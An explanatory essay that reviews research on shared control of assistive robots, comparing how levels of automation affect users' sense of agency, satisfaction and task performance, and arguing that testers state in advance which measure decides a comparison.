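Grasps with higher agency ratings tended to have longer paths (r = 0.52), which Collier and colleagues see as a possible trade-off between agency and performance. But the correlation combines all five levels of assistance, and more assistance both straightens the path and lowers agency. It therefore doesn't show that people who feel more in control take longer paths at a given level of assistance. Some grasps with a lot of assistance had nearly the shortest possible path and still got agency ratings above the neutral point.

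Agency ratings were also lower when the angle between the user's command and the arm's movement was larger. Collier and colleagues suggest that software could monitor this angle as a sign of the immediate feeling of agency. But their questionnaire measured people's judgement of agency, so they haven't yet tested whether the angle tracks the feeling.

### Where people set the dial

The same participants then grasped a bottle and a golf ball on a tee, and could set the machine's share themselves with a dial. Over 192 grasps, the average share was distributed as follows:

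| Machine's average share | Grasps |
|---|---|
| At or near 0.5 | 53.6% |
| Around 1 | 20.3% |
| 0 | 4.7% |
| Other values | 21.4% |

The dial started at 0.5 every time, so settings near 0.5 may not mean that people like to share control equally. Participants didn't change the dial while steering in two thirds of the grasps, and they made a change large enough to notice in only 15.6 percent. They may have liked the default, or they may have been too busy with the joystick to adjust the dial. Starting it at a random value would help distinguish these explanations. If people who started at 0.2 mostly stayed near 0.2, their settings would depend mostly on the default rather than on how much control they preferred.

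The grasps far from the default are more informative. About four times as many of them had nearly full assistance as had none. Assistance lowered people's sense of agency, but there is little sign here that they gave up assistance to regain that sense.

Most participants were under 31, and Collier and colleagues caution that the findings may not apply to people with disabilities. People who can pick up a can themselves lose nothing by steering a robot badly for a few minutes, but those who would otherwise wait for a carer might care more about getting the can. Or they might value the steering more because they control so little else.

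### What people with disabilities preferred

In *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction* (Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, 2010), ten people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm in weekly sessions for three weeks. One group steered it manually. The other clicked on an object on a screen, and the arm fetched it. By the end, both groups took about the same time, but the automatic mode required significantly less effort, according to a later article on the study, *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012).

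Satisfaction was nevertheless slightly higher with manual control, at 2.19 compared with 2.00 on a scale from −3 to 3. This is weak evidence of a preference, because nobody used both modes. If there were five people in each group, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.3, larger than the difference. In interviews, participants thought they could benefit from the robot's autonomy but also liked being in charge.

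In the automatic group, people who had needed more clicks were much less satisfied (r = −0.90), while in the manual group the relationship was weak (r = −0.30). Kim and colleagues conclude that people tolerate their own poor performance better than a machine's. That is plausible, but the evidence again comes from very few people. The manual group also became considerably faster over the three weeks, so a one-afternoon test would have made manual control look worse.

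Letting people choose is a better way to learn what they prefer. Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, had 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, adjust a robot arm's assistance to their own liking. All of them settled on a setting, but Collier and colleagues report that these settings did not give the best performance, and that people chose them even after trying the one that did.

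In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (2020), Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues studied a robot that fed fruit to ten people with impaired mobility. In one mode, the person chose how the robot speared the fruit, when it approached and how it brought the fruit to the mouth. In each of three others, the robot made one of these choices itself. Ratings did not differ significantly between the modes, though ten people are too few to rule out a preference.

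Nobody in this study steered the robot arm directly. One participant, who had access to an arm without any autonomy, estimated that eating one piece of fruit with it would take about 45 minutes, while the study's trials took 1.5 minutes on average. With a gap that large, the practical question is which decisions the user wants to keep. One person said, "I didn't like having it do step by step", and wanted to give a single command and control only the speed. Another preferred the robot to work by itself and ask him what to do only if it made an error.

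The six participants with the most severe impairments gave significantly higher ratings on the questions about autonomy than the other four did. Their ratings were higher across the modes, which suggests that people who need the robot more are more positive about it, not that they want it to decide more.

### When people still feel in control

Assistance doesn't always weaken the sense of agency. In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021), people used a joystick to keep a cursor at the centre of a moving bar. Software reduced the cursor's distance from the centre by a fixed percentage, so a cursor that would have been 100 pixels off appeared 67 pixels off with 33 percent automation and 5 pixels off with 95 percent.

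| Automation | Feeling of control, compared with no automation |
|---|---|
| 33% | Higher |
| 66%, 80%, 85% and 90% | No significant difference |
| 95% and 100% | Lower |

Participants didn't know about the assistance and couldn't see where the cursor would have been without it. With a little help, the cursor moved roughly as they expected and they did better, so they could credit themselves with the improvement. With 95 percent automation, even careless steering produced almost perfect tracking. Ueda and colleagues suggest that people compare expected with actual movement, also use other clues such as how well the task is going, and rely most on whichever seems most reliable.

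The participants in the robot arm study knew about the assistance and could see the arm move in a different direction from the stick. Seeing this conflict may matter more than knowing about the assistance. Ueda and colleagues cite an experiment by Inoue and colleagues in which assistance increased people's sense of agency even though they knew about it. They also cite a flight simulator study by Berberian and colleagues, in which agency fell as the software took over whole steps of a manoeuvre, such as choosing a new heading. Software that takes over a step leaves the person nothing to do in that step, unlike software that corrects her movement.

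The timing of assistance also matters. *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses* (2025) describes an artificial hand that tightens its grip when an object slips. The automatic tightening lowered users' sense of agency, but less so if the hand waited 400 or 500 milliseconds, about as long as users took to react. Longer delays appeared to lower it again. Some people with high agency ratings didn't notice the well-timed help.

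It also matters who decided what the machine should do. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, described four household robots to 21 people and asked how much agency they would feel with each. A statistical model of the answers gave these ratings on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Robot | Sense of agency |
|---|---|
| The user steers it | 3.4 |
| It works by itself as the user has taught it | 2.5 |
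| It works by itself as the manufacturer programmed it | 1.5 |
| A hired operator steers it remotely | 1.4 |

These people only imagined using the robots. Their preferences also changed with the task. Most were happy to let a robot water the plants by itself, but they overwhelmingly wanted to steer it themselves when it prepared a snack for a child with allergies. A person may therefore want different levels of autonomy for the two jobs, even from the same robot.

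### Feeling in control without being in control

A high agency rating doesn't prove that someone has much influence. In *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency* (Nakashima and Kumada, 2022), people pressed a key to brake a moving circle. They knew that in 86 percent of trials the circle would stop automatically, whatever they did. In half of those trials, it flashed when they pressed the key. They reported a greater sense of agency over stopping the circle when it flashed, although the flash had no effect on its movement.

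A designer could make an unmanned boat beep whenever its operator moves the stick. The beep might make her feel more in control without helping her keep the boat off the rocks, and she might take longer to notice that an override wasn't working. Testers should therefore also measure how much the operator's commands change what the machine does.

### Different measures, different winners

Two studies from 2026 show how much a ranking of assistance modes can depend on what testers measure. In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2026) had 30 healthy adults control robots in a simulated kitchen through eye movements and brain activity. Users generally preferred the most automatic mode, in which they chose only a meal and a drink. This mode also had the lowest workload and the best usability scores, but agency ratings did not differ significantly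 between any two modes.

This seems to contradict the robot arm study, but extra manual control is less useful if the interface often misreads the user's commands. Brain signals are noisy, so a mode with more commands also had more opportunities for error. The automatic mode offered only meals that the designers had set up in advance, a drawback that wouldn't show up in a short test.

Liang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Shared Autonomy*, compared three ways of controlling a pair of robot arms, with ten people using each. One group had no assistance. In another, a fixed geometric rule triggered it. In the last, it started when software detected signs of stress, frustration, fatigue or sadness. The hardest task was to put test tubes in a rack:

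| | No assistance | Geometric rule | Signs of distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the test tube task completed | 53% | 57% | 40% |
| Average time on that task | 155 s | 134 s | 140 s |
| Overall feeling of control, all tasks (0 to 10) | 5.8 | 6.5 | 7.4 |

People whose assistance depended on signs of distress felt most in control but completed the least of this task. They were also slightly less satisfied overall than those with the geometric rule. Liang and colleagues did not test whether chance could explain the differences between these small groups. Their software also identified the correct emotional state, out of seven, only 26 percent of the time, so the results are weak evidence for responding to emotions. They do show that different designs can rank best for feeling of control, satisfaction and success.

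Combining the measures into one score hides the choice between them in the weights. Suppose one robot arm scores 1.0 for speed and 0.5 for control, and another scores 0.6 and 0.9. With equal weights, both score 0.75. The faster arm scores higher only if speed gets more than half of the weight.

Testers should therefore state before the test which measure will decide the result and whose priority it reflects. For a survey boat, the client's need for usable data matters more than the operator's enjoyment. For an arm that helps someone eat and drink at home, the user has the strongest claim to decide how much speed to give up for control, provided the arm is safe. The user's preference can also affect how much good the arm does over the years, because people may stop using an arm they dislike, even if it is fast.
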